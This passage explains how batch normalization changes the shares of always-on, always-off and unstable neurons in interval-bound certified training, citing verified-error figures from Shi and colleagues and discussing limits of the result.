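Full batch normalization nearly tripled the share of neurons that were always on and reduced both kinds of error. It also increased the number of unstable neurons by about a third, but they remained rare. Rescaling cannot change a neuron's phase by itself, so it must affect these shares by changing training. Shi and colleagues suggest that it makes the network easier to optimize, which leaves less reason to switch neurons off.

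These networks probably also used the paper's other two changes, smaller starting weights and a penalty for loose bounds and unbalanced phases. Without those changes, batch normalization still reduced the verified error from 69.4 to 67.0 percent. Leaving it out after the fully connected hidden layer removed nearly all of this gain.

The result may not carry over to ordinary training, whose objective doesn't penalize wide intervals. In Shi and colleagues' network, batch normalization cut the share of neurons that are always off by about 15 percentage points, and nearly all of those neurons became always on. Interval-based training discourages unstable neurons because they loosen the bounds. In the centring illustration, where nothing discourages instability, more than half of the neurons that stopped being always off became unstable instead.

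The imbalance is also partly specific to interval arithmetic. Backward linear bounds treat an always-on neuron as exactly linear, so training with them gives less reason to switch neurons off. When Shi and colleagues trained with both kinds of bounds combined, about 19 percent of neurons were always on even without the penalty for unbalanced phases. Batch normalization still reduced the verified error in that setting, from 68.0 to 66.9 percent in one version, so balancing the phases is probably not its only benefit.

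Shi and colleagues used only interval arithmetic to verify their networks. Their lower verified error means they verified more images without branching, but they did not measure how long an exact verifier would take on the rest.
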